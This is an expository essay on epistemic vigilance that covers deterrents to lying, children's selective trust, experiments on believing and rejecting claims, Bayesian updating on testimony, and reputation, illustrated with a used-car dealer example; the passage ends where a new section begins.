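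Listeners' mistakes also weaken the deterrent. Suppose that in each round the listener has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking an honest speaker for a liar. Telling the truth no longer guarantees future trust, and the trust a liar risks would probably have ended sooner anyway. The expected penalty for lying falls from 4.5 to about 1.9, so the speaker again gains by telling the lie worth 3.

All of this assumes that the listener can recognise the speaker. Rich and Zollman list recognition and repeated meetings as the two requirements of their model. A dealer who can reopen across town under another name escapes the penalty even if every buyer remembers the old name. The listener must also eventually learn either whether a particular claim was true or, as with the begging chick, whether the speaker makes it suspiciously often, and neither is possible with a promise about the afterlife.

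Finally, the speaker needs a future worth protecting, with no known end. If both sides know which meeting is the last, the speaker has nothing to lose by lying in it, so the listener ignores whatever the speaker says. Being caught lying in the second-to-last meeting then has no consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

The used-car dealer may not get enough repeat business from any one buyer to stay honest. When dealers told the truth, they averaged $500 a visit, and a lie about a bad car gained $1,000. Even if the buyer has a 90% chance of discovering the slipping gearbox, honesty pays only if future business with that buyer is worth more than 2.2 visits to the dealer (1,000 ÷ (0.9 × 500)). Few people go back to the same dealer that often, so the deterrent has to come largely from other customers who hear about the lie.

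The 90% figure also assumes a fairly alert buyer. If she blames her own driving for the gearbox trouble, or forgets what the dealer said about it, *p* falls and the lie becomes safer for the dealer.

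## How do listeners judge who to believe?

A source check is an assessment of whether a speaker is competent and well-intentioned on the matter at hand. For example, a buyer can't learn much about a car's gearbox in ten minutes, so her decision depends largely on whether she thinks the dealer knows the car's history and would tell her about a fault. According to the theory of epistemic vigilance that Sperber and colleagues set out in 2010, people start checking as soon as someone speaks to them, usually without noticing.

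### Trust and vigilance

Sperber and colleagues define vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust in general. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People walk close together without hesitation, even though anyone might bump into anyone else, by accident or on purpose. They can trust each other largely because they all watch where others are heading and look out for the occasional absent-minded or aggressive person. This normally takes too little attention to spoil the walk, and people become more alert when something looks wrong.

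Listeners have a harder job than pedestrians, though. Pedestrians can see a collision coming, and whoever causes one may get hurt too, whereas a liar usually gains from the lie and the listener may never find out. The comparison explains how people can trust others while staying watchful, but it doesn't show that listeners are good at spotting lies.

The main rival view is that people believe what they hear by default and examine it only when something prompts them to. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in the early 1990s by showing people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted while a FALSE signal appeared tended to remember the statement as true, as we would expect if people accept statements automatically and need a further step to reject them.

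Sperber and colleagues object that participants in this experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance. Default trust also has a logical problem, because someone who checks only when the circumstances call for it has to recognise those circumstances, which already takes some vigilance.

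Sperber and colleagues propose that hearing a statement starts two processes at once. One works out what the speaker means, provisionally treating the message as trustworthy, while the other assesses whether it is. The buyer can therefore understand "it runs perfectly" without believing it. Sperber and colleagues accept that people may still lean towards believing what they understand, which they consider reasonable because most communication is honest. Both sides expect people to believe most of what they hear, but they disagree about whether checking runs constantly at a low level or has to be switched on.

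### Competence and benevolence

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable speaker must be benevolent as well as competent. They use "benevolent" narrowly, to mean intending to share genuine information with the listener. A mechanic who dislikes his customers but tells them the truth about their brakes is benevolent in this sense. A devoted friend who insincerely says "your muffins are the best ever" is not, though she may be benevolent on other topics.

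A speaker's competence and honesty both vary from one conversation to the next. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is generally worth trusting on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, because she still knows the subject but now has a reason to mislead. A mechanic may know far more about gearboxes than about tax, and may be franker about a car with his sister than with a customer. Ideally, a listener would set a separate level of trust for each combination of speaker, topic, audience and occasion.

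It also helps to know whether an unreliable speaker is incompetent or dishonest. Listeners can ignore an incompetent speaker, whose words are mostly noise, but they can still learn from a dishonest one if they know what the speaker wants. In the used-car game, a dealer who said "bad" was always telling the truth, because no dealer gained by calling a good car bad. If someone always lies about which of two boxes holds a prize, the listener can find it by opening the box the speaker didn't name. Children take several years to work this out.

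### Children prefer speakers who have been right

Children show early signs of checking what others say. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, 16-month-old infants noticed when someone used a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often contradicted statements they believed to be false.

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, asked whether children also remember who was wrong. Three- and four-year-olds watched two adults name objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The children could then learn the names of unfamiliar objects from the same two adults. Those who could consistently say which adult had been right or wrong trusted the new names from the accurate one.

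Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004), in *The ontogenesis of trust*, found the same preference in most four-year-olds, who also expected the accurate speaker to stay accurate. But these children ignored even that speaker when the testimony contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective about whom they trusted.

Children who prefer an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one might be favoring accuracy or just avoiding inaccuracy. To separate these explanations, Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, tested 131 children and added a neutral speaker, who drew attention to objects without naming them. Four-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker to the neutral one and the neutral speaker to the inaccurate one. Three-year-olds avoided the inaccurate speaker but showed no preference between the other two. Mascaro and Morin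 (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, suggest that the younger children took accuracy for granted, so they didn't trust a speaker more for naming objects correctly.

In all these experiments, the child chooses between two speakers, which makes checking easier than usual. The buyer on the car lot has only one dealer and has to decide whether to believe him.

### Why three-year-olds believe a liar

Children find it much harder to decide who to believe. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested three- to five-year-olds in three studies. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a "mean" one. In the second, the experimenters described a single speaker as a liar. Four-year-olds understood that the speaker's claims were false, but three-year-olds believed them, even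 after hearing that the speaker always lied. In the third, the experimenters told the children what the speaker wanted instead of calling the speaker a liar, so the children had to infer the lie from the motive. Children began to be able to do this at around four and improved over the next two years.

Being misled repeatedly doesn't stop three-year-olds from trusting the person who misleads them either. In a 1999 experiment by Couillard and Woodward, which Mascaro and Morin describe, an adult pointed to one of two bowls while the child looked for a sticker. The children knew that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they didn't find it. She pointed to the empty bowl ten times in a row, and each time the children then saw where the sticker had been. The youngest still didn't learn to look under the other bowl.

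The type of signal seems to affect whether listeners believe it. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by marking it with an arrow. All the children searched the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those who heard the false statement kept believing it.

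Three-year-olds who seem to distrust a misleading arrow but not a misleading voice have probably just learned from the results to avoid the arrow. In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) told 25 three- and four-year-olds that a puppet was mean and didn't want them to find a woollen pompom hidden in one of two boxes. In each of ten rounds, the puppet placed a paper marker on the empty box. Children chose the marked box 62% of the time in the first two rounds, before they had seen any results, and 16% of the time in the last two.

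Then a different puppet, which the experimenter called nice and helpful, used the marker. If the children had learned to distrust the mean puppet, they should now have chosen the marked box, but they chose it only 20% of the time. They had apparently concluded that the marker meant "not here" and that the mean puppet had been helping them. The result applies best to unfamiliar signals. A separate group that met only the nice puppet followed its marker 62.5% of the time, not reliably better than chance, so the marker had no firm meaning to give up. Three-year-olds already know what "it's in the red box" means and can't reinterpret it so easily.

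Mascaro and Morin consider three explanations for this trust. Three-year-olds may lack the self-control to resist what an adult tells them, they may not yet grasp that a statement can be false, or they may be capable of doubt but rarely see a reason for it. The first seems unlikely, because three-year-olds reject a confident adult's statement when it contradicts what they can see. There is good evidence against the second too. When an experimenter told three-year-olds outright that a puppet's statement was "not true", they worked out where the hidden object was, though many later misremembered the puppet as having sent them to the right place.

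That leaves the third explanation, which Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2016) tested in three studies with 125 preschoolers. They found that three-year-olds can hide information and even lie in simple settings. They think young children miss deception because they take a trusting stance that supports verbal communication. Mascaro and Morin suggest that children revise this stance at about four because they begin to spend more time with other children, whose interests conflict with theirs more often than their carers' do. The timing is consistent with this suggestion, but a lot else changes at that age.

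### How adults allow for a speaker's motives

Adults clearly take motives into account. In an Ipsos poll cited by Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, 50% of people trusted teachers and 12% trusted politicians. Oktar and colleagues wanted to know how people arrive at such judgements, so they modelled a listener who asks why the speaker chose to say this. The model assumes that a speaker recommending an option weighs two things:

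value to the speaker = *λ* × (listener's gain) + (1 − *λ*) × (speaker's own gain).

The speaker's benevolence, *λ*, ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer from the recommendation how good the option probably is.

In a simplified example, one of two credit cards is worth $100 more to you than the other. Someone who knows which is better recommends the DoubleCash card, and will receive a bonus if you sign up for it. Let *λ*, the weight they put on your interests, be 0.6 for a close friend and 0.1 for a stranger, with the remaining weight on their own interests. If DoubleCash is the worse card, the friend will still recommend it only if 0.4 × the bonus is more than 0.6 × $100, which means a bonus above $150. The stranger will recommend it for any bonus above about $11.

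| Bonus | Close friend's recommendation | Stranger's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Informative | Informative |
| $100 | Informative | Worthless |
| $1,000 | Worthless | Worthless |

A large bonus makes the recommendation useless as evidence, because the speaker would have made it whether the card was good or bad. In the full model, speakers don't always pick their best option, so trust declines gradually as the bonus grows instead of vanishing at a threshold.

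Oktar and colleagues gave a similar scenario to 77 US adults, who imagined the recommendation coming from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner who received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card higher when they considered the person more altruistic and lower when the bonus was bigger. Ratings fell below neutral for a well-paid stranger, so some participants evidently suspected that the card was worse than its rivals.

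A larger follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), added scenarios about buying a house and taking a prescribed medicine. Among 626 participants, average ratings across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. A second experiment, with 555 participants, ruled out a simpler rule that could explain most of these ratings, which is to distrust anyone who is being paid. It included cases in which adviser and listener shared the pay-off, and in those cases a larger incentive made people trust the advice more, as the model predicts. For example, a mechanic's advice about the brakes is more believable if he will be riding in the car, because he has a strong personal interest in their working.

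These experiments show that people can reason well about motives when the motives are obvious. Each participant saw all the bonuses side by side, which made them hard to overlook. The first experiment also excluded 44 people who didn't recognise that an adviser benefits more from a better reward, such as a 5% commission instead of none. Real advisers rarely announce their commission, and some listeners apparently wouldn't see why it matters if they did.

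In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants could learn from others who had stronger or weaker incentives to be accurate. Many did not take these incentives into account, even though the experimenters had made them clear. A large group were less accurate when working alone, and so had more need of good advice, but they were also less able to tell from the incentives which sources were more accurate.

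Listeners can also miss a motive that shows up only in a speaker's choice of words. *Under the Influence*, a 2026 paper on vigilance in language models, cites recent work finding that people are not vigilant towards speakers who exploit the inferences listeners normally draw. The dealer who says "It passed its inspection in March" relies on the buyer to assume that he would have mentioned anything that went wrong afterwards.

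Distrust can also distort what honest speakers say. Chung and Harbaugh studied experts who may gain from recommending one option over another. When listeners know about the bias, they partly discount a recommendation for the favoured option. When they are unsure whether the expert is biased, biased experts lie more, and unbiased experts push the option that bias wouldn't favour, to be more persuasive. An honest mechanic might tell a customer she can put off a repair she needs, because recommending it would make him look greedy. According to Chung and Harbaugh, disclosing incentives helps but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

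Knowing about a speaker's motive can also lead people to examine the message more carefully. In a 2020 study by Gierth and Bromme, which Oktar and colleagues cite, people interpreted a scientist's misleading evidence more accurately when they knew the scientist had links to a lobby.

### Advice that contradicts one's own opinion

People often give advice too little weight, even when it would improve their answers. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Suppose two people are equally good at estimating what a repair will cost, and their errors are independent. Averaging the two estimates would cut the typical error by about 29%. Someone who gives the other person's estimate only a quarter of the weight still cuts it by about 21%. Discounting advice this much loses fairly little accuracy, and it offers some protection if the adviser is lying.

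In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, Watson and Morgan tested whether people discount advice because they fear it is dishonest. Pairs of participants answered the same questions online, one after the other. The second player answered once, saw either the first player's advice or actual answer, and then answered again. When the players had an incentive to compete, first players gave less honest advice, and second players were less influenced by what they saw.

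Listeners respond to a conflict of interest, as the vigilance theory predicts. But fear of dishonesty may not explain why people underuse advice from someone with no reason to mislead them. People know their own reasons for an answer but often don't know the adviser's, which could lead them to favour their own answer even if they never suspected deception.

### Faces and general impressions

Working out what each speaker knows and wants on each topic takes effort. Sperber and colleagues say that people are often willing to make that effort, but also commonly rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy.

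Listeners form impressions of a speaker's trustworthiness very quickly. In a 2006 study by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues discuss, participants looked at photographs of faces for either a tenth of a second or as long as they liked, and rated each person on several traits. The correlation between the quick and the unhurried ratings was 0.73 for trustworthiness. It was slightly lower for attractiveness, at 0.69, even though a photograph can actually show attractiveness. For competence and aggressiveness it was 0.52.

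These figures show that people who look at a face for longer reach much the same verdict on it, but not whether that verdict is right. A crooked dealer with an honest face will mislead a buyer whether she glances at him or studies him. Watching how he behaves won't help her much either, since people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner.

Listeners also let their general impression of a speaker affect whether they believe that speaker on unrelated topics. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children from the age of four prefer to learn from someone who is more knowledgeable, but also from someone who is older, stronger or nicer, even though physical strength, for example, has no bearing on whether someone knows what an object is called. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* notes that young children forced to choose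 between a well-meaning speaker and a competent one often choose the well-meaning one, although the evidence is mixed. An adult makes the same mistake by asking a kind uncle about the gearbox instead of a bad-tempered mechanic.

Many social psychologists argue that there is little general trustworthiness to detect, because behaviour depends heavily on the situation and observers attribute too much of it to character. Sperber and colleagues partially defend general impressions. Some people care more about the future than others, which means a higher *δ* in the deterrence condition. They have more to lose by lying, so they may adopt a policy of honesty even when a particular lie would benefit them. Such people would be more trustworthy generally, and their reputation and everyday manner could show it.

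But a dishonest dealer can also cultivate a trustworthy manner, and has a strong incentive to. The defence works better for reputation, at least when the reputation comes from past customers who later learned whether their gearboxes were sound.

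## How do listeners judge what to believe?

Some claims are easy to judge no matter who makes them. Sperber and colleagues point out that someone who says in French that they can say a few words of French must be telling the truth, and that someone who says "I am mute" can't be. Most claims are harder to judge because the listener has to compare them with what she already believes and with any reasons the speaker offers. Checking the content this way can lead her to doubt a friend she trusts or believe a dealer she doesn't trust.

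### Understanding without accepting

A speaker usually wants to be understood and to get the listener to believe or do something, but can achieve the first without the second. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have argued that listeners interpret other people's words in whatever way makes them mostly true. If listeners did only that, they would rarely understand a claim and still reject it.

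Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners look for the meaning that would be worth their attention if it were true, even when another meaning is easier to believe. In their example, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic. The easiest reading for him to believe is that Joan has some money, as nearly everyone does, but that wouldn't answer his objection. He therefore takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, which he doesn't believe, and has to decide whether to change his mind about Joan.

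Doubts about the speaker can also change what a listener takes the words to mean. Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and epistemic vigilance*, discusses a couple, Carol and John, who have left their child with a babysitter while they are at a party. The sitter normally leaves at midnight, but Carol has arranged for her to stay until one. John knows this, but Carol doesn't realise he does. At 11.30 Carol is bored and says "It's late", hoping John will think they have to get back for the sitter. If John assumes she is being honest, he will look for another meaning, for example that they might miss the last train. He can work out what she meant only by considering that she might be deceiving him.

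### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

René Descartes thought that people could hold an idea in mind before deciding whether it was true. Baruch Spinoza thought that people accepted an idea as part of understanding it, and that only rejecting it took a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two ways of labeling books in a library. In Descartes's library, the staff put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. In Spinoza's, they tag only the novels. This saves work, but a novel that nobody has tagged yet looks like nonfiction.

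Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and only afterwards mark it as false if necessary. They had 35 students learn supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After some sentences, a signal told the students TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the signal, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. They later had to say whether each sentence was true, false, one they had been told nothing about, or one they had never seen.

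| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption made students worse at remembering which sentences were false, but not at remembering which were true, as Spinoza's view predicts. Gilbert and colleagues also had some evidence that students weren't just guessing "true" when they had forgotten. When students wrongly claimed to know about sentences they had never seen, they called those sentences false more often than true.

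The evidence is more limited than its influence suggests. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the key percentages come from about 70 answers. Correct answers for these sentences fell by 20 percentage points, but the share remembered as true rose by only 12. The interruption evidently left some students unsure of the answer rather than believing something false.

A second experiment is harder for a theory of vigilance to explain. Women watched video clips of smiling men and learned which smiles expressed real happiness and which were fake. They later identified 65% of the fake smiles correctly, but only 35% when they had been interrupted, whether they learned that a smile was fake before or after seeing it. If people can choose to start from doubt, a warning beforehand should have helped. But this time the only possible answers were "true" and "false", so anyone who had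 lost track had to pick one.

### When listeners have something to go on

Gilbert's students knew nothing about the invented words and had no reason to care about them. The replies to Gilbert changed one or both of these features. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found no automatic acceptance when a statement's falsity mattered, as with "this person is liberal", which, if false, suggests that the person is conservative. They did get the Hopi result with "this person walks barefoot to work", because learning that this is false tells people almost nothing.

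Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, varied how much people already knew. They gave 36 psychology students statements labelled true or false, and interrupted half of the labels with a tone. For false statements the students had no firm view on, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur", the interruption reduced correct answers from 55% to 45%. For obviously false ones, such as "Soft soap is edible", it reduced them only from 83% to 79%. This smaller drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so interruption may still do a little harm even when people know better.

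Richter and colleagues also looked for signs that people assess statements as they read them, since students could have ignored the labels and worked out during the test that soap isn't edible. In their third experiment, 32 students saw three-word statements one word at a time and had to judge whether a word was spelled correctly, regardless of whether the statement was true. But when the last word was spelled correctly, students took an average of 893 milliseconds to say so if it completed a false statement, and 744 if it completed a true one. The falsehood seems to have prompted a "no" that interfered with the "yes" they needed to give. For misspelled words, where the right answer was "no", false statements delayed the response by only 46 milliseconds.

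Others have questioned what the Hopi experiment measured. In *Descartes versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) found that people appear to believe automatically when they have to judge a claim true or false, but not when they can say they are undecided. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false for true more often than true for false when the claims were plausible, as Gilbert had found, but the pattern reversed when the claims were implausible. In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, Ford and Nadarevic (2025) return to this pattern to separate what people remember from what they guess.

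Someone who has forgotten a label can still guess it, so Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people 60 advertising claims for made-up brands, such as a jam supposedly free of additives. Most claims carried a badge saying that a consumer institute had found them true or false, and the rest were unchecked. People remembered both kinds of badge equally well, whichever kind they saw more often. If the mind tagged only falsehoods, they would have had trouble telling the claims marked true from the unchecked ones. Nobody was distracted, so the study shows how people store such labels but not what happens when something interrupts them.

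The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* suggests that people label a claim as true or false only when the label is informative. In a trivia quiz, it helps to know which answers are wrong as well as which are right, but knowing that a translation is wrong hardly helps someone learning a language.

Some researchers still defend the idea of automatic belief. Mandelbaum, in *Thinking is Believing*, argues that people cannot consider a proposition without believing it. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, point to a 1993 experiment in which Gilbert's team gave distracted participants a crime report containing details marked as false. The participants still recommended longer prison sentences when the false details made the crime look worse, and shorter ones when they favoured the offender. They used the false information to make a decision, which goes beyond misremembering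 a label. But they knew nothing about the case beyond the report, much like the students reading about twyrins.

Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people can check whether a claim is plausible and fits what they already believe, but think this takes effort, so people often don't do it. The spelling experiment is good evidence against that for familiar facts, since people seem to notice falsehoods about them even when they have no reason to look. But Porot and Mandelbaum may well be right about claims people hear while doing something else, if the claims are about unfamiliar things, such as the gearbox of the particular car a buyer is looking at.

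### What happens when a claim doesn't fit

Nobody can compare each new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners do something that takes less effort, which is to check a claim against the beliefs they already call to mind to understand it. They call this coherence checking. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. To make sense of this, you call to mind a few things you believe about Gil and about doctors, including that it takes many years to become one. These beliefs and Lucy's claim can't all be true, so you have to give something up. You can decide that Lucy is wrong or that Gil isn't a doctor.

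When someone tells you something that conflicts with what you believe, whether you reject the claim or change your mind depends on how much you trust the speaker and how sure you are of your belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, you reject the claim. If you guess from Gil's looks that he is in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you change your mind, because he knows his own age. When you are confident in both the speaker and your belief, you usually have to think consciously about which to give up.

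This check uses only the beliefs that come to mind, so a listener can miss a lie by failing to recall the fact that contradicts it. A buyer who hears "one careful owner" may not recall that the advertisement described the car as a former taxi. The check also can't detect a lie that is consistent with everything the listener knows. For example, a seller's false claim that the car "runs perfectly" is consistent with a ten-minute test drive in which nothing went wrong.

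### How much should one claim change a listener's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a listener should move. Let *p* be the probability she gives the claim before hearing it, *a* the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. Then

P(true | asserted) = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that her gearbox needs replacing, and a mechanic tells her that it does. He says this to 90% of customers who need a new gearbox and to 20% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 customers like her, 100 need a new gearbox, and he tells 90 of them so. He also tells 180 of the 900 who don't need one. Only 90 of the 270 customers he tells need a new gearbox, so the probability that she needs one rises from 10% to about 33%. She would be right to take the claim seriously and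 still think it is probably false.

A more careful mechanic tells 95% of customers who need a new gearbox that they need one, and says the same to 2% of those who don't. Now 95 of the 113 customers who are told they need a gearbox do need one, so the probability rises to 0.84. Nearly all of the difference comes from the false alarms. Cutting them from 20% to 2% would alone raise the first mechanic's figure to 0.83, while catching 95% of bad gearboxes instead of 90% would raise it only to 0.35. So a listener learns most from speakers who rarely make a claim when it is false, whether because they know the subject or because they don't want to mislead her.

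Often the customer doesn't know which kind of mechanic she has. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, hearing the claim should raise her belief that the gearbox needs replacing to 48%. It should also lower her belief that the mechanic is careful from 50% to about 30%, because careless mechanics give this bad news more often. She ends up partly believing the claim and trusting the mechanic less, which is roughly how people respond to surprising news.

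A listener who reasons perfectly will also reject some surprising truths. If she had initially put the chance of a bad gearbox at only one in a thousand, even the careful mechanic's word would raise her estimate to less than 5%, so he would have to offer something besides his word to convince her.

### Arguments for people who don't trust you

The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that arguments work differently from ordinary assertions. If someone tells you there is a seashell in their pocket, you believe it because they said so, but if they give you an argument, they want you to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises. When a mechanic drains the gearbox oil and shows a customer the metal shavings in it, a customer who knows what shavings mean no longer needs to believe that the mechanic is honest.

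Sperber and colleagues describe a less mechanical case. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead she says, "He has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately." Andy may have noticed the visits himself, or he may take her word for something so uncontroversial. Either way, Barbara has brought to mind a fact that his own check had missed, and he can now see why Steve might have a girlfriend there.

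Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly so that they could persuade wary listeners and assess other people's reasons, so as to be persuaded only when they should be. They think reasoning is strangely bad at helping individuals reach better conclusions on their own, which is the more familiar view of its purpose. People fail simple logic problems and look mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe. This one-sidedness is a serious fault in someone trying to find the truth alone, but we would expect it if people reason mainly to persuade others.

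If the theory is right, people should be better critics of other people's arguments than of their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. They then assessed what they thought were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid than when it was valid, so they weren't rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

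Logic problems have answers that anyone can verify, but most real-life arguments don't. Porot and Mandelbaum contend that people tend to reject evidence when it threatens a belief central to how they see themselves. They cite a study of 86 countries in which partisanship was about 6 percentage points higher just before an election, when voters can learn most about all the candidates, than in quieter periods. This is weak support, because campaigns also rally people to their side in other ways, and Porot and Mandelbaum grant that the increase probably has more than one cause.

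An argument can also mislead even if every step is correct. The buyer can closely examine a genuine certificate from the March inspection and still not learn that the gearbox failed in April.

### Are people hard to fool?

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people are "more gullible than they are suspicious". Mercier argues nearly the reverse in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks people start out reluctant to accept anything that conflicts with their own beliefs, though trust and good arguments can overcome this reluctance. On this view, people err mostly by rejecting too much. According to Porot and Mandelbaum's summary of the book, Mercier looks for gullibility where one would expect to find it, such as in propaganda, brainwashing, advertising and fake news, and finds little good evidence of it. For example, in 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on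 political campaigns' attempts to persuade American voters through methods such as home visits and mailings. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero.

People often give others' advice too little weight, and Vorms and colleagues found that they also tend to misremember implausible truths as false. Both findings fit Mercier's view. Excessive doubt may also be more common than it looks, because it is harder to notice than misplaced trust. For example, a car buyer who walks away from an honest dealer never learns that the car was fine, whereas one who trusts a crooked dealer finds out when the gearbox fails.

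Experiments on repetition are a problem for Mercier's view. Participants tend to rate statements as truer if they have read them earlier in the experiment, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Porot and Mandelbaum list studies that found it for fake news, conspiracy theories and claims that participants knew to be false. Repetition even raised ratings for "The Earth is a perfect square." Gilbert and colleagues had found something similar with an imaginary animal called a glark. Students who had learned facts about glarks rejected false statements about them 83% of the time, but only 76% if they had speed-read the same statement about ten seconds earlier.

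The usual explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and take this ease, or fluency, as a cue that it is true. Fluency can have the same effect without repetition. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance. Familiarity is of some use as a cue, because a claim that several people have made independently is more likely to be true. But a dealer who says "it runs perfectly" three times has given the buyer no more evidence than if he had said it once. Legibility is an even worse guide to the truth, as is the smooth prose that an AI system can produce on any subject.

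Repetition can make a claim seem slightly more likely without making people believe it. A participant who moves from "certainly false" to "almost certainly false" contributes to the effect in the repetition studies, and hardly anyone leaves the laboratory thinking the Earth is square. Porot and Mandelbaum go too far in thinking that the simplest explanation of these studies is that exposure to a claim causes belief. Small shifts matter more when a decision is close. In the used-car game, a buyer who is 65% sure that the car is good expects to lose $100 by buying it, but at 68% she expects to gain $80, so a little repetition could be enough to make her buy it.

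Rumours may be weaker evidence of gullibility than they seem. In 2016 a story spread that a pizzeria in Washington, DC, was hiding a child-abuse ring, and many Americans said they believed it. Mercier points out that most of them did little about it. Someone convinced that children were imprisoned in a restaurant would surely do more than leave it a bad review. One man did take the story at face value and went there with a rifle. Mercier thinks that most of the others held the belief shallowly, without connecting it to what else they knew or how they acted. Some people may also profess such beliefs largely to show whose side they are on.

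This explanation fits many cases. Checking takes effort, and a person who is wrong about a distant pizzeria or the shape of the Earth usually suffers no harm from the mistake. The same person may be very hard to convince when buying a $6,000 car. But a mistaken belief can harm other people, as it did the pizzeria's staff.

Mercier's claim risks becoming impossible to refute if we treat every false belief as one that people don't really care about. Bloodletting is a useful test because patients who believed in it lost blood, and some died from it. Mercier answers that the treatment appealed to people because it is natural to imagine an illness as something bad inside the body that has to be let out. He may be right, but then the content check did not protect these patients, because what the doctor told them fitted what they already believed.

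## How does reputation make lying costly?

Reputational accountability is the loss of future trust and cooperation that follows when people discover that a speaker has misled someone. Suppose a dealer tells a buyer that a car runs perfectly, and three weeks after the sale the gearbox starts to slip. She complains about him to her brother, her colleagues and a neighbour who is looking for a car, and the neighbour buys from someone else. The buyer's checks failed to catch the lie on the day of the sale, but the dealer is now losing money because of it.

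Any step in this process can fail. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the buyer discovers the fault, and a 70% chance that she then remembers what the dealer said and tells people. The lie earned him $1,000, and honest dealers make an average of $500 a visit, so honesty pays only if her complaints, when she makes them, would lose him more than about 3.2 visits (1,000 ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 × 500)). A buyer with a few friends who need cars could lose him that many, but one who keeps quiet probably couldn't.

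### A penalty that only liars pay

Scott-Phillips (2008), in *The Social Evolution of Pragmatic Behaviour*, argues that reputation keeps human speech honest. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out two of the three ways a signal can stay honest. Some signals are impossible to fake. A red deer's roar reveals its size because the stag already lowers its larynx as far as its anatomy allows, so it can't sound any bigger. Other signals, such as the peacock's tail, are costly to produce. In the third case, a deterrent makes only dishonest signals costly.

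Words are easy to fake and take little effort to produce, which leaves only deterrents to explain why speech is reliable. Scott-Phillips considers a rival proposal from the anthropologist Chris Knight, in which people prove their commitment to a group through demanding rituals and the group then trusts what they say. But someone could perform the ritual and lie the next day, because the effort it took is unrelated to what they say afterwards. The case for deterrents still depends on ruling out every other explanation, and it doesn't consider a plain dislike of lying.

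Lachmann and colleagues left open why anyone would take the trouble to punish a liar instead of leaving it to others. Scott-Phillips answers that nobody has to make a sacrifice when the punishment is a bad reputation. For example, someone who avoids a dishonest car dealer punishes him just by trying not to buy a bad car.

He repeats the argument in a summary of a later book for the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015), where he says people risk rejection if they lie "too often or in a too cynical way". In 2008 he said direct tests of the idea would be welcome, since most of his evidence was about cooperation in general. In several economic games, for example, people kept cooperating only when their reputation was at stake.

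### Losing partners as well as belief

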